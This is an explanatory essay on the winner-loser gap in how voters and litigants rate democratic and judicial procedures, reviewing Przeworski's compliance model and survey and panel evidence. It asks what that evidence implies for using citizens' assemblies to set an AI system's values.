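# The winner-loser gap in trust of democratic and judicial procedures

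## Why it matters whether losers think the procedure was fair

The winner-loser gap is the difference between how winners and losers rate the procedure that decided between them. Political scientists have measured it mostly after elections, when the losing party's supporters tend to report less trust in the count and less satisfaction with democracy than the winning party's supporters. The gap interests them because an election settles a dispute only if the losers accept the result.

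The American midterms of November 2026 are a recent example. In the two polls reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms ‘free and fair’* (2026), 55 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans expected a free and fair vote. After a Democratic victory, 93 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans thought the vote had been free and fair. Thad Kousser, who co-directs the centre at UC San Diego that ran the polling, likened the question in Texas Public Radio's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* to asking people after an overtime basketball game whether they trust the referees.

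An older study from Minnesota shows the same habit. The state's 2008 Senate race between Norm Coleman, a Republican, and Al Franken, a Democrat, went to a recount in which the campaigns challenged thousands of ballots, and Franken ended up 312 votes ahead (Kopko, Bryner and colleagues, *In the Eye of the Beholder?*, 2011). While the result was still in dispute, Peter Ubel and Brian Zikmund-Fisher showed 899 adult Minnesotans four badly filled-in ballots and asked whom the voter had meant to choose. They asked how the respondents themselves had voted only afterwards (Duke University, 2010). On all four ballots, Coleman's voters were less likely to award the vote to Franken, and Franken's voters were biased the opposite way. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to three groups that saw different names on the ballots. *Partisan Vision Biases Determination of Voter Intent* (2011) reports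 that, for each ballot, the probability of so large a bias arising by chance was below two in a thousand. The respondents were judging single ballots, and nobody had yet won, but a recount consists of such judgments, and the respondents made them according to whom they wanted to win.

### Why losers comply

Every election leaves some people under a government they voted against. The best-known explanation of why they accept this comes from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who in 1991 defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. *Political Parties and Loser’s Consent in American Politics* applies his later wording, that incumbents "lose elections and leave when they lose", to the aftermath of the 2020 presidential election.

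In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski considers why losing incumbents would leave office by replacing the election with a coin toss, which need not be fair. The incumbents stay on heads and leave on tails. The winner takes a share *x* of the pie, more than half, and must toss the same coin again when the term ends. The loser gets the remaining 1 − *x*. Przeworski argues that the losers may comply even though nobody could think the coin picked the better government or expressed the will of the people.

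Let *e* be the probability that the incumbent wins the next toss. A loser who accepts defeat receives 1 − *x* now, plus the value of staying in the game from the next round on, which depends on the loser's chance of winning, 1 − *e*. The loser complies if that total is greater than the expected value of a violent conflict. The winner agrees to toss again if *x* now plus the value of future rounds is greater than the expected value of the fight that would follow a refusal. If both sides do better by following the rules, they will comply without police to enforce them.

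Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner takes 0.7 of the pie and the loser 0.3, that a share in the next round is worth 80 per cent of the same share today, and that rebellion is worth 2.0 to the loser on the same scale. If the coin is fair, complying is worth 0.3 now and 2.0 later, or 2.3 in all, so the loser complies. If the incumbent, meaning whoever won the previous round, has a 90 per cent chance of winning each toss, complying is worth only about 1.94 and the loser does better to rebel. The loser gets 0.3 in the current round in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prospect of winning later.

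Przeworski thinks that voting adds information, because each side can estimate from the count how many people would resist, and on which side, if somebody broke the rules. He rejects another explanation for why losers comply, that people feel bound by decisions they took part in even before they know the result: "I know no evidence to the effect that participation induces compliance." He offers some evidence for his own view, that losers wait when their turn is likely to come. Democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. These are correlations, and by his account national income mattered far more than either factor.

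On this theory, a loser has to believe only that the procedure leaves a real chance of winning later, and need not admire it. Somebody who believes that officials rigged the last count has little reason to expect an honest one next time. For that person *e* is close to 1, whatever its true value, and the sum above favours resistance. So a mistaken belief that the procedure is unfair can do as much damage as a correct one. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* accordingly presents Przeworski's argument as a theory of democratic fragility as well as of stability. *Losers' Consent*, a project page from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), links political conflict, and in extreme cases civil war, to how losers judge the political system.

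### What researchers measure

In this research, a *winner* is a citizen whose preferred side won a vote, a case or a decision, and a *loser* is one whose side lost. In parliamentary systems, where several parties may share power, researchers usually count people as winners if the party they voted for enters government. The *winner-loser gap* is the average rating that winners give a procedure or institution minus the average rating that losers give it. *Political support among winners and losers* (Martini and Quaranta, 2019) uses 11-point scales for satisfaction with democracy and trust in parliament. If winners averaged 6.0 on such a scale and losers 5.2, the gap would be 0.8 points. The gap doesn't measure the overall level of trust, so it is the same in a country where winners average 9 and losers 8 as in one where winners average 3 and losers 2.

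The kind of rating people give also matters. From the 1960s, the American political scientist David Easton distinguished *specific support*, which is approval of how an institution is performing now, from *diffuse support*, which is commitment to an institution or its rules that does not depend on liking its latest decisions. A voter who is furious about a pension cut might tell a pollster that she is dissatisfied with the way democracy works. Her specific support has dropped, but her diffuse support is intact if she would still oppose a president who offered to shut parliament and reverse the cut by decree.

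Survey questions do not divide neatly into the two kinds. The most common one asks how satisfied people are with democracy in their country. Martini and Quaranta treat the answers as a judgment of how the regime's procedures work in practice. Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, class the same question as a measure of specific support, and object that the answers also reflect the state of the economy and opinions of the current government. If they are right, a wide gap in satisfaction is weaker evidence about commitment to elections than it looks.

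Tomic and colleagues define *losers' consent* as accepting the result, recognising the new government's right to carry out its policies, and abiding by those policies, whether or not the losers are pleased. Losers who withhold consent might defy the laws of an elected majority, refuse a peaceful handover or revolt. Tomic and colleagues object that much earlier work treats a gap in satisfaction as missing consent, although some disappointment among losers is inevitable in any democracy. They pair consent with *winners' restraint*, the winners' acceptance of limits on what they may do with their victory. The two also depend on each other in Przeworski's model, since a winner who takes everything or rigs the next coin toss removes the loser's reason to wait for it.

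Three more terms distinguish things that people often confuse when they talk about "a fair result". *Outcome favourability* is how far a decision gives a person what they wanted. *Designed fairness* covers the features of a procedure that an outsider can check, such as equal votes, a hearing for both sides or a judge with no stake in the case. *Perceived fairness* is a person's own judgment that the procedure was fair. Two neighbours who take a boundary dispute to court can get the same hearing from the same impartial judge, so designed fairness is the same for both. The one who loses the strip of land may still be convinced that the judge had made up her mind beforehand.

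Many people would say that we should judge a procedure's fairness by its design, regardless of the outcome. In *Losers' Dissent*, Schäfer and Wenker (2025) state this norm for elections: citizens should accept the result of a free and fair vote whichever party they chose. How closely people's actual judgments follow this norm is an important empirical question.

### The hope behind procedural agreement

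People who cannot agree on what to decide may still agree on how to decide it. If one resident wants the town's empty lot to become a park and another wants flats, neither may be able to persuade the other, yet both may accept a referendum. This is *procedural agreement*, and it is attractive because nobody has to give up a conviction or be persuaded that the other side has a point. Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, makes a related distinction between democracy as a method for processing whatever conflicts a society has and democracy as the embodiment of values that particular groups want it to realise. Procedural agreement fits the view of democracy as a method.

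A procedural agreement requires more of losers than Przeworski's coin toss does. In his account, losers comply as long as it is in their interest. Under a procedural agreement, they are supposed to stand by the result because they accepted the procedure, which is close to the view he rejected for lack of evidence. The difference is easy to miss in a country with regular elections, where losers have both reasons to comply. It is easier to see when a decision is hard to revisit and losers may not get another chance to win.

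The same hope motivates proposals to use a procedure open to the public for *AI value-setting*, the choice of which values and rules an AI system is trained to follow. Suppose some people want an AI system to discuss assisted dying neutrally, and others want it always to discourage the practice. Neither group is likely to persuade the other, but both might accept the decision of an assembly of citizens chosen by lot if each side got a hearing.

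### The argument against that hope

The winner-loser gap suggests a reason to doubt it. Spelled out, the doubt takes five premises:

1. People rate a procedure as fairer when it gives them what they want.
2. This effect is large compared with the effect of the procedure's own quality.
3. Expected results have the same effect before the decision is made.
4. People who judge a procedure unfair withdraw their consent.
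5. Choosing an AI system's values resembles elections and court cases in the relevant respects.

If all five hold, whichever group expects to lose in the assembly on assisted dying will call the procedure unfair before it begins, so the groups may never agree to be bound by it. If they do agree, the losing side will think the assembly unfair once it has reported and will refuse to be bound, and running the assembly better will do little to change their minds. A procedural agreement would then hold only among people who liked the result, who needed it least, so it could not replace agreement on assisted dying itself.

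The first two premises are easy to confuse, but an example shows the difference. Suppose people rate a procedure's fairness from 0 to 10, starting at 3 and adding *b* points if it is well designed and *c* points if they win. Premise 1 requires only that *c* be above zero, while premise 2 requires *c* to be large relative to *b*. Suppose also, in line with premise 4, that people withdraw their consent from any procedure they rate below 5. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, losers rate a well-designed procedure 6 and continue to consent, while even winners rate a badly designed one only 4. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 3, losers rate the well-designed procedure 4 and withdraw their consent, while winners rate the badly designed one 6 and accept it. The winner-loser gap equals *c*, so it exists in both cases, and finding one does not by itself show that procedural agreement fails.

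The premises also differ in how much damage their failure would do to the argument. Without premise 1, there is no effect of winning to worry about. If premise 2 is false, good design can raise losers' ratings enough to keep them in the agreement, and the practical task is to build good procedures. The argument fails just as completely if premise 4 is false, even if the first three hold, because a procedural agreement only needs losers to comply, even if they grumble. Premises 2 and 4 are matters of degree, since an agreement can survive the defection of a few people without much power but still break when a powerful minority defects.

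The failure of premise 3 would resolve less of the problem. People could then agree in good faith while the result was still open, so there would be no worry that an agreement would never form. But they might still go back on the agreement after losing.

Premise 5 differs from the others. If AI value-setting is unlike elections and court cases, the evidence from voters and litigants supports neither the pessimistic conclusion nor the hopeful one. People might care less about how a chatbot answers than about who governs them, and so accept losing more readily. But the choice of values might also be hard to reverse, in which case the losers would lack the reason to wait that Przeworski's losers have.

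## How large the gap is across democracies

People who voted for a governing party are, on average, more satisfied with how democracy works than people who voted for the opposition. Dawson (2026) assembled surveys from 92 democracies in *The development of the winner-loser gap* and found that the difference grew from about 5 points on a 100-point scale in 1995 to about 10 in 2024. This fits premise 1 of the argument against procedural agreement. Judging premise 2, that winning matters a lot compared with the quality of the procedure, requires knowing how big the gap is and how it changes under different institutions.

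### From survey answers to a gap

The calculation uses each respondent's satisfaction with the way democracy works in their country and the party they voted for. Most surveys offer four levels of satisfaction, from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". Dawson combined seven survey projects, some of which use longer scales, so he converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the four levels become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

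Simply subtracting the losers' average from the winners' would mislead in a sample pooled from many countries. Suppose Danes are content and Hungarians are not, and the survey happens to reach mostly winners in Denmark and mostly losers in Hungary. The subtraction would then count the difference between Danes and Hungarians as an effect of winning. So Dawson estimated, separately for each year:

satisfaction = baseline + β × winner + adjustments for age, gender, education and country

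Here *winner* is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and β is that year's gap between winners and losers who live in the same country and are alike in age, gender and education.

Other researchers compare shares of people. *Satisfaction Not Guaranteed* (Wagner, Dufour and Schneider 2003) merged the four answers into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". A gap in shares can look far wider than a gap on the scale. If every loser moved from "fairly satisfied" to "not very satisfied", the satisfied share among them would fall from 100 per cent to zero, while their average on Dawson's scale would fall only from 0.67 to 0.33. For the same reason, comparing Dawson's 10 points with the 47-point difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called the 2026 midterms free and fair does not show that Americans are five times as divided.

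### Who counts as a winner

In presidential systems, Dawson counts as winners the people who voted for the president's party or coalition at the last presidential election, so the 2026 midterms did not change which Americans count as winners. In parliamentary systems, he follows the usual rule and counts everyone who voted for a governing party. *Losers' Consent* (2005), an often-cited book by Anderson, Blais, Bowler, Donovan and Listhaug, applied a similar rule. Martini and Quaranta put abstainers, and people who had forgotten or would not reveal their vote, into separate categories, so neither the winners' average nor the losers' average includes them.

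The rule is awkward where parties share power. Van der Meer and Kern (2019) point out in *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* that Labour was the largest party in the Netherlands in 1977 and 1982, yet Christian Democrats and Conservatives formed the government. Labour's voters therefore count as losers, though some of them may have thought on election night that they had won. Voters for a small party that gained seats but stayed in opposition may also feel that they won.

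Daoust, Plescia and Blais (2021), in *Are People More Satisfied with Democracy When They Feel They Won the Election? No*, used surveys from before and after seven elections in Canada, Germany and Spain to compare whether voters thought their party had won with whether it entered government. Of the people who had voted for a party that entered government, 93 per cent said their party had won, as did 16 per cent of opposition voters. The change in satisfaction with democracy was more closely tied to whether a voter's party entered government than to whether the voter felt it had won. Among opposition voters, satisfaction rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale for those who thought their party had won and 1.5 points for those who thought it had lost. Among government voters, it rose by 9.1 points for those who thought their party had won and 5.2 points for the 141 who thought it had lost.

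The usual coding of winners and losers seems to capture something that matters to people, though "winning" may be the wrong name for it. Daoust and colleagues suspect that voters are responding more to the policies they expect from the new government than to the pleasure of victory. The gap would then largely reflect outcome favourability.

### Satisfaction, trust and fairness

Besides satisfaction with democracy, surveys ask how far people trust their parliament and whether they think an election was fair. A person might answer these three questions quite differently. In 2015 the UK Independence Party took 12.6 per cent of the British vote and less than 0.2 per cent of the seats. One of its voters could believe that officials had counted every ballot correctly, yet be dissatisfied with how British democracy works and distrust a parliament in which hardly anyone represented her. Premise 1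 is about ratings of fairness, so a gap in satisfaction supports it only indirectly.

Researchers dispute what satisfaction with democracy measures. Wagner and colleagues observe that people differ in what they have in mind by democracy as well as in how well they think it is doing. One respondent may be judging the voting system and another the health service. They report that some critics want researchers to stop using the question. Wagner and colleagues keep it as a rough summary of how far people think the system falls short of what it should be. Because the question measures specific support, it leaves open whether losers remain committed to elections. Tomic and colleagues examined that commitment across 35 elections.

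The gap is similar in size whether it is measured by satisfaction or by trust. Martini and Quaranta analysed 162 surveys from 30 European countries between 2002 and 2015, with 294,647 respondents. They found a gap of 0.70 points for satisfaction with democracy and 0.64 for trust in parliament, both on scales from 0 to 10.

### A gap of 0.7 points

Their model predicts a satisfaction score of 4.55 for a winner and about 3.85 for a loser who is otherwise the same. The gap of 0.701 is 7 per cent of the scale. These predictions are for one standard type of respondent, so the raw averages would differ.

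Whether 7 per cent is a lot depends on how widely individual answers spread around their average, which is usually measured by the standard deviation. In Dawson's data, the standard deviation is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Dividing the 0.70-point gap by 2.9 gives 0.24 standard deviations. The 2.9 comes from a different set of surveys, but the smaller spreads that Daoust and colleagues report would still give a result between 0.25 and 0.3. If both groups' answers follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of 0.24 means that a randomly chosen loser would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen winner about 43 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap.

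Which side a person voted for is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how satisfied they are. Small average differences can still matter politically, particularly if the most dissatisfied losers are also the most willing to act.

The size of the gap doesn't measure how content losers are. In Martini and Quaranta's estimates, the gaps in trust in parliament and satisfaction with democracy are nearly identical, yet winners' trust in parliament, at 3.65, is lower than losers' satisfaction with democracy. A change in the gap also doesn't indicate whether either group has become more satisfied. Dawson found that the gap had shrunk slightly in both South Korea and the United States. In South Korea, winners and losers had both become more satisfied, while in the United States both had become less satisfied, the winners a little faster. The gap had grown by similar amounts in Poland and the United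 Kingdom, but Polish winners had become more satisfied, while British losers had become much less satisfied. Dawson warns that the trends for single countries are noisy.

### Countries that share power

The gap also varies widely between countries. In Martini and Quaranta's surveys, the gap in satisfaction ranged from 0.22 to 1.28 points. It was narrow in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Finland and Belgium, and wide in Cyprus, Hungary, Croatia, France and Spain.

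The oldest explanation for differences in the gap is how a country divides power. The political scientist Arend Lijphart placed democracies on a scale from *majoritarian* to *consensual*. In a majoritarian democracy, the electoral rules favour large parties and one party tends to govern alone. In a consensual democracy, seats follow votes closely, several parties govern together, and the government has to bargain with parliament and organised interests. Losers in a consensual system keep more influence, and their party may join the next coalition. In 2014 the Sweden Democrats won 12.8 per cent of the vote, almost the same share as the UK Independence Party won a year later, and got 14 per cent of the seats.

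Anderson and Guillory (1997), in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy*, combined Lijphart's index with surveys from eleven European democracies. Losers were more satisfied with democracy in consensual systems than in majoritarian ones, while winners were more satisfied the more majoritarian the system was. Lijphart, citing their work, put the gap in a typical consensual democracy at over 16 percentage points less than in a typical majoritarian one. Eleven countries are weak evidence for a claim about institutions, however many people are surveyed in each, because one unusual country can skew the result. Wagner and colleagues, who used a European survey from autumn 1990 to compare their results with Anderson and Guillory's, adjusted separately for one such country, Italy, where only about a quarter to a third of people were satisfied, against more than half elsewhere.

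Martini and Quaranta's larger sample supports the part of the finding about losers. Winners were about equally satisfied under both types of system. Losers' support was about one point higher in the most consensual country than in the most majoritarian one, a difference larger than the average winner-loser gap of 0.7. If institutions cause that difference, it counts against premise 2, because consensual institutions would then raise losers' support as much as winning would.

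There are reasons to doubt that consensual institutions narrow the gap. Martini and Quaranta also tracked countries over time, and when a country became more consensual, its gap did not narrow. This is a weak test because such changes are usually small, but the Netherlands and Switzerland may have contented losers for some other reason. Major reforms are rare, but New Zealand replaced a majoritarian voting system with a proportional one in the 1990s. According to van der Meer and Kern's review, voters there then thought the political system was more responsive, but their trust in government did not change in the same way.

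The same review describes the evidence on power-sharing as inconclusive. *Losers' Consent* reported smaller gaps where the electoral system was more proportional, where more actors could veto a decision, and in federal states. Other researchers found no effect of proportionality, or found that the effect of consensual institutions disappeared once they accounted for economic inequality. A global analysis by Farrer and Zingher (2018) could help reconcile some of these results, since it found a pronounced difference between majoritarian and proportional systems only in well-established democracies. Perhaps losers need to see a few changes of government before they believe that a proportional system will give them another chance to govern.

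Some of the effect might also result from how studies code winners and losers. One study reviewed by van der Meer and Kern found that supporters of a junior coalition partner gained no more satisfaction than supporters of an opposition party with seats in parliament. Coalition countries have many such junior-partner voters, and the standard rule counts them all as winners. This would lower the winners' average and narrow the gap even if losers were no more satisfied. It could explain why Anderson and Guillory found less satisfied winners in consensual systems. It fits poorly with Martini and Quaranta's results, in which losers' scores were higher and winners' scores hardly differed.

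### Better government and better democracy

Martini and Quaranta found that the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers was about as large in well-governed countries as in less well-governed ones. They measured quality of government with an index of government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. In countries with better scores, winners and losers were both more satisfied, by about the same amount. The same happened within countries as their government or economy improved.

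This result is more encouraging for procedural agreement than the unchanged gap suggests, because the losers' ratings rose. In the earlier example of *b* points for good design and *c* for winning, it resembles a larger *b* with the same *c*. The resemblance is loose because the index covers how the state works in general rather than how it runs elections.

The gap also seems to depend on the quality of democracy. In *Winning, Losing, and the Quality of Democracy*, Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville (2023) studied 163 elections in 51 countries between 1996 and 2018. They found that the gap was narrower in better electoral democracies, both because losers were more satisfied and because winners were less elated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winners average 7 and losers 5 in a weak democracy, and 6.5 and 5.5 in a strong one. The gap is half as large in the strong democracy, but losers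 are only half a point more satisfied, so using the gap to measure losers' goodwill would overstate the improvement.

Dawson argues that independent courts and protected civil liberties limit what a government can do to the people who voted against it. If so, the protections that losers depend on also make victory less valuable to winners, which plausibly explains why the gap is narrower in better democracies. Martini and Quaranta may have found no such narrowing because they measured honest and effective administration, which benefits everyone, and because their 30 countries were all stable European democracies, where opposition parties were probably safe enough already.

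### Polarized and populist voters

Within one country, some voters react to a defeat much more strongly than others. Janssen's *Losing the vote, losing the faith* studies the British general elections of 2015 and 2019, using surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. The Conservatives won a majority both times, so their voters were the winners. Janssen measured two kinds of polarization: *affective polarization*, which combines warmth towards one's own party with dislike of the others, and how far apart voters believed the parties' policies to be. After each election, winners became more satisfied with democracy and losers became less satisfied. Both changes were larger among voters who scored high on either kind of polarization. The effects were considerably stronger in 2019.

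The gap is also larger among voters with populist attitudes. Schäfer and Wenker define a populist as someone who sees politics as a struggle between a united, honest people and a corrupt elite, and who regards disagreement with the people as illegitimate. Someone who believes this will find it hard to explain a loss unless the system is rigged. Using surveys from 39 countries, Schäfer and Wenker found that defeat lowered satisfaction nearly three times as much among the most populist voters as among the least populist. They found the same pattern in 200 elections across 57 countries when they used the populism of a voter's party as a stand-in for the voter's own attitudes.

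Schäfer and Wenker's German data come from the 2017 and 2021 elections and include each person's satisfaction beforehand. The gap between winners and losers vanished at the bottom of the populism scale and was about 12 points out of 100 at the top. This result depends heavily on voters for the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party. Without them, the extra effect of populism was no longer statistically significant. Schäfer and Wenker had expected this, since the AfD attracts the most populist voters, but it leaves some doubt about whether populist beliefs themselves make defeat harder to bear or the result reflects something particular to AfD supporters. Few Germans are likely to be at either extreme, since the average populism score for each party's voters was between 0.55 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

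Even so, some losers show no gap, which is evidence against the idea that outcomes affect everyone's judgment in the same way. An average gap of 7 points may therefore come from a large group who barely react and a smaller group who react strongly.

### The growth since 1995 and repeated defeat

Dawson's working paper, published by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, covers 1.24 million survey responses from 1995 to 2024. Over that time the gap rose from 5.5 to 10.3 points on the 100-point scale, or from about a fifth of a standard deviation to just over a third. Winners' satisfaction stayed roughly level, while losers' satisfaction fell until it was hard to distinguish from that of nonvoters. The gap grew at about the same rate when Dawson weighted countries by population.

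He tested whether the gap is related to the quality of a country's electoral democracy, including freedom of expression and association, and to how far its society has split into hostile camps. Experts rate each country on both every year. Within countries, he estimates that a fall in the democracy rating of a tenth of the scale was associated with a gap about 3.6 points wider. Changes in the rating account for about 27 per cent of the growth in the gap, with a margin of error from 15 to 47 per cent, leaving most of the growth unexplained.

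The estimate for polarization was 17 per cent and was not statistically significant. Dawson sees little evidence here that polarization is responsible, which seems to conflict with Janssen's results. But his margin of error runs from below zero to 57 per cent, so polarization could have contributed as much as democratic decline did, or nothing. The two studies also measured different things. Janssen compared individuals just before and after an election, when emotions are high. Most of Dawson's respondents answered at some other point in the electoral cycle, and he had one polarization score for each country and year. Polarization may make the immediate reaction to a result stronger without much affecting how losers feel two years later.

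Dawson did not follow the same people, so "losers became less satisfied" means that the losers of 2024 were less satisfied than those of 1995. In the United States, the two groups are largely different people because the parties alternate in the presidency. In Hungary, Turkey or South Africa, where one party has governed for long stretches, they are more likely to be the same people, or at least supporters of the same parties. The gap grew most in countries with the least turnover in government.

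Other studies also suggest that repeated defeats are worse than a single one. According to van der Meer and Kern, *Losers' Consent* found that support fell with repeated losses, especially after the second in a row. *Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate* (Curini, Jou and Memoli, 2012) found in 31 countries that current losers were less dissatisfied if they had won before, though it describes the influence of past results as marginal. Among people used to winning, victory raised satisfaction only if the government's views were close to their own. This is consistent with Daoust and colleagues' suspicion that policy matters more than the thrill of winning.

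The pattern among losers fits Przeworski's model, since people who have won before have some reason to think they will win again. But these comparisons cannot separate his explanation from simpler ones. Habitual losers may have chosen parties that never govern because they were already unhappy with the system. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* notes that firm causal evidence has been lacking even for the basic gap. Where one party keeps winning, the opposition may be discouraged by repeated defeat, or it may be responding to a government that really has made itself harder to defeat. Dawson concedes that his data cannot distinguish between the two.

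## Whether losing itself causes the distrust

Opposition voters may be less satisfied with democracy because they lost, or they may have chosen their party because they already distrusted the system. In the second case, they would have been just as dissatisfied before the vote. Daoust, Nemčok, Broniecki and Loewen also point out in *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* (2024) that parties that enter government tend to have many supporters. Their voters may be satisfied because so many fellow citizens share their views, regardless of who governs.

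Whether losing causes distrust matters to groups trying to agree on a procedure. If it does, a group could accept the procedure in good faith and turn against it after losing. If distrustful people lose more often, their distrust should be visible during negotiations, when negotiators can try to address it.

### How researchers isolate the effect

A *panel* interviews the same people before and after an election. A voter's upbringing and long-standing opinion of politicians are the same at both interviews, so they cannot explain a change between the two. But events between the interviews can, including the election itself. *Elections Increase Satisfaction With Democracy* (2025) argues that holding an election makes people more satisfied, apart from any effect of winning or losing. Losers in a panel might then become more satisfied overall even though losing lowers their satisfaction. This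 could be why opposition voters became slightly more satisfied in the panels that Daoust and colleagues used.

*Difference-in-differences* removes whatever affects both groups equally:

effect = (winners after − winners before) − (losers after − losers before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an election raises everybody's satisfaction by 3 points, winning adds another 4 and losing takes away 1. Winners rise by 7 and losers by 2, so the formula gives 5, which is the correct total effect of winning rather than losing. This assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if neither had won. The formula also cannot show how much of the 5 comes from winning and how much from losing. Winners would still rise by 7 and losers by 2 if the election had raised everybody by 6, winning had added 1 and losing had taken away 4. This is a limitation for the argument about procedural agreement,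 which depends on what happens to losers.

The third design compares different people interviewed before and after an election result. Large surveys take weeks to complete, and sometimes the result arrives partway through. Whether an interviewer reached a voter the day before the news or the day after is mostly chance. If voters for the losing side who answered just after the news are less satisfied than those who answered just before, the news is the likely reason. Researchers fit one line to the answers before the date and another to the answers after it, then measure the gap between the lines at that date. This method, called a *regression discontinuity in time*, needs many interviews close to the date and measures only immediate changes.

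### The five weeks after the American election of 2000

In November 2000 Americans voted for a president and then waited five weeks to learn whether George W. Bush or Al Gore had won. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, interviewed 1,462 of its 1,555 post-election respondents before 13 December, the day Gore conceded. They knew the result was extremely close, but not whether their candidate had won. The survey interviewed some of them again in 2002.

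While the result was open, about 87 per cent of both Bush voters and Gore voters were satisfied with democracy. By 2002 that share had risen by 7.1 percentage points among Bush voters and fallen by 5.7 among Gore voters, which gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 12.8 points. The estimate changes little when the comparison is limited to Bush and Gore voters with similar incomes, education and other characteristics (13.3), or when it is adjusted for changes in income and political interest between the two interviews (12.3).

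These figures are good evidence that the two groups moved apart because only one side got the presidency. They are weaker evidence about the effect of defeat itself, because by 2002 Gore's voters had also lived under Bush's government for almost two years. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which also fell between the interviews, may have hidden part of the effect by making losers feel better about their country. Among people who said in 2002 that seeing the flag made them feel "extremely good", Bush voters were not detectably more satisfied than Gore voters.

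The election was also unusual because it ended with a Supreme Court decision on the Florida recount. A Gore voter could object to how the dispute was settled for reasons other than having lost. Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues object more generally that this was one unusual contest in one country, and that the interviews were too far apart to show what happened when the uncertainty ended.

### Waiting for a government in Norway, the Netherlands and Iceland

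Their own study examines the moment when voters learn who will govern. In countries where several parties share power, voters may know how many seats each party has won without knowing which parties will form the government. If being in government is what makes people winners, then winners should become more satisfied when they hear who is in the new coalition, and losers less satisfied. Popularity cannot explain such a change, since everyone has known the vote shares for weeks.

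The researchers searched 389 surveys from 57 countries for ones that interviewed people both before and after the announcement, and where the composition of the government had been hard to predict. They found three: Norway in 1997, the Netherlands in 2012 and Iceland in 2017. Together, these surveys included 4,118 respondents interviewed within about a month of the announcement.

Neither group's satisfaction changed as expected. Losers' satisfaction did not change detectably, and winners' fell by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval: a fall of 0.02 to 0.61). Rumours might have reached voters before the announcement, or the news might have spread slowly, so the researchers repeated the test for every day from 30 days before the date to 30 days after. Only three of 120 estimates were significant in the expected direction, about what chance would produce.

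Among people who answered after the announcement, the winner-loser gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the Netherlands and more than 0.5 in Iceland, but it was not statistically significant in Norway. If there was no jump at the announcement, the Icelandic gap probably existed beforehand. That would fit either rival explanation: satisfied people chose certain parties, or supporting a popular party is satisfying in itself.

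The result for losers is less informative than it looks, because the study had little *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real effect. It had an 84 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 0.5 standard deviations among losers, but the whole winner-loser gap in Martini and Quaranta's 30 European countries is about 0.24. If half of that gap came from losers becoming less satisfied, the fall would be 0.12, and the study would have had only about one chance in nine of detecting it.

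Low power does not explain the result for winners, since the interval lies entirely below zero. But it only just excludes zero, and a fall among winners is so odd that chance is a reasonable explanation. Alternatively, some voters may have been pleased to see their party in office but displeased with its coalition partners. In Iceland, for example, the Left-Green Movement went into government with the conservative Independence Party.

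### An effect that takes weeks

*Sore losers on election night?* (Bäckström, 2025) used the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, covering 21 national elections between 2004 and 2021 that happened to take place while the European Social Survey was interviewing people. For each election, Bäckström identified the day the result became definite. In Italy in 2006, for example, about 24,000 votes out of 38 million separated the two blocs and Silvio Berlusconi refused to concede, so Bäckström used the day the supreme court confirmed Romano Prodi's victory.

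He expected losers to become less satisfied as soon as they knew the result, but they did not. This is stronger evidence than the null result from the three coalition countries, because his widest comparison had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting a change of a quarter of a standard deviation. It also had at least an even chance of detecting a fall of 0.12. The result was the same when he used trust in political parties, the police or public officials instead of satisfaction.

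Winners as a whole did not change significantly either, but those who described themselves as interested in politics changed by about 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 10. One significant change among several groups could be due to chance, but this one persisted however many days Bäckström included, and it disappeared when he pretended that the result had arrived on a different day. Earlier panel studies had suggested the same pattern. He cites *Differentiating winners* (Singh, Karakoç and Blais, 2012) as one reason to expect that most of the immediate change would occur among winners.

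The larger change came later. Where the government changed hands, supporters of the outgoing government were still more satisfied than supporters of the incoming one during the first 30 days. That gap then shrank, and a few weeks after the result supporters of the incoming government became the more satisfied group. Where the government won re-election, the gap stayed roughly constant throughout. Trust in parliament followed similar patterns.

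In Bäckström's data, the more satisfied side changed when the government did. This is hard to explain if distrustful people simply choose losing parties, because they should stay distrustful when their party wins. His evidence for the slow change is weaker than his evidence about the first day, because he compared people who answered in different weeks, and late respondents are often people who were hard to reach. He adjusted for age, education, income and political views, but late respondents may also differ in other ways.

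The new gap seems to last once it has formed. Loveless (2020) also used interview dates that were close to random and found that time since an election did not affect the satisfaction of winners or losers. Loveless takes this to suggest that satisfaction responds less to election results than researchers had assumed. It could equally mean that people's satisfaction adjusts within weeks and then stays level until the next change of government.

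### Whether the studies really disagree

Differences in timing explain most of the apparent conflict. The study of coalition announcements looked for a jump on a particular day, Bäckström found that a new gap takes weeks to form, and the Americans gave their second interview almost two years later. A slow change would produce all three results, but it would not produce the fall among winners in the coalition study, and it only partly fits the first American interviews. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was still president at the end of 2000, so on the European pattern Gore's voters should have been more satisfied than Bush's, but the two groups were equally satisfied. The old gap may have already closed, or there may have been none that year.

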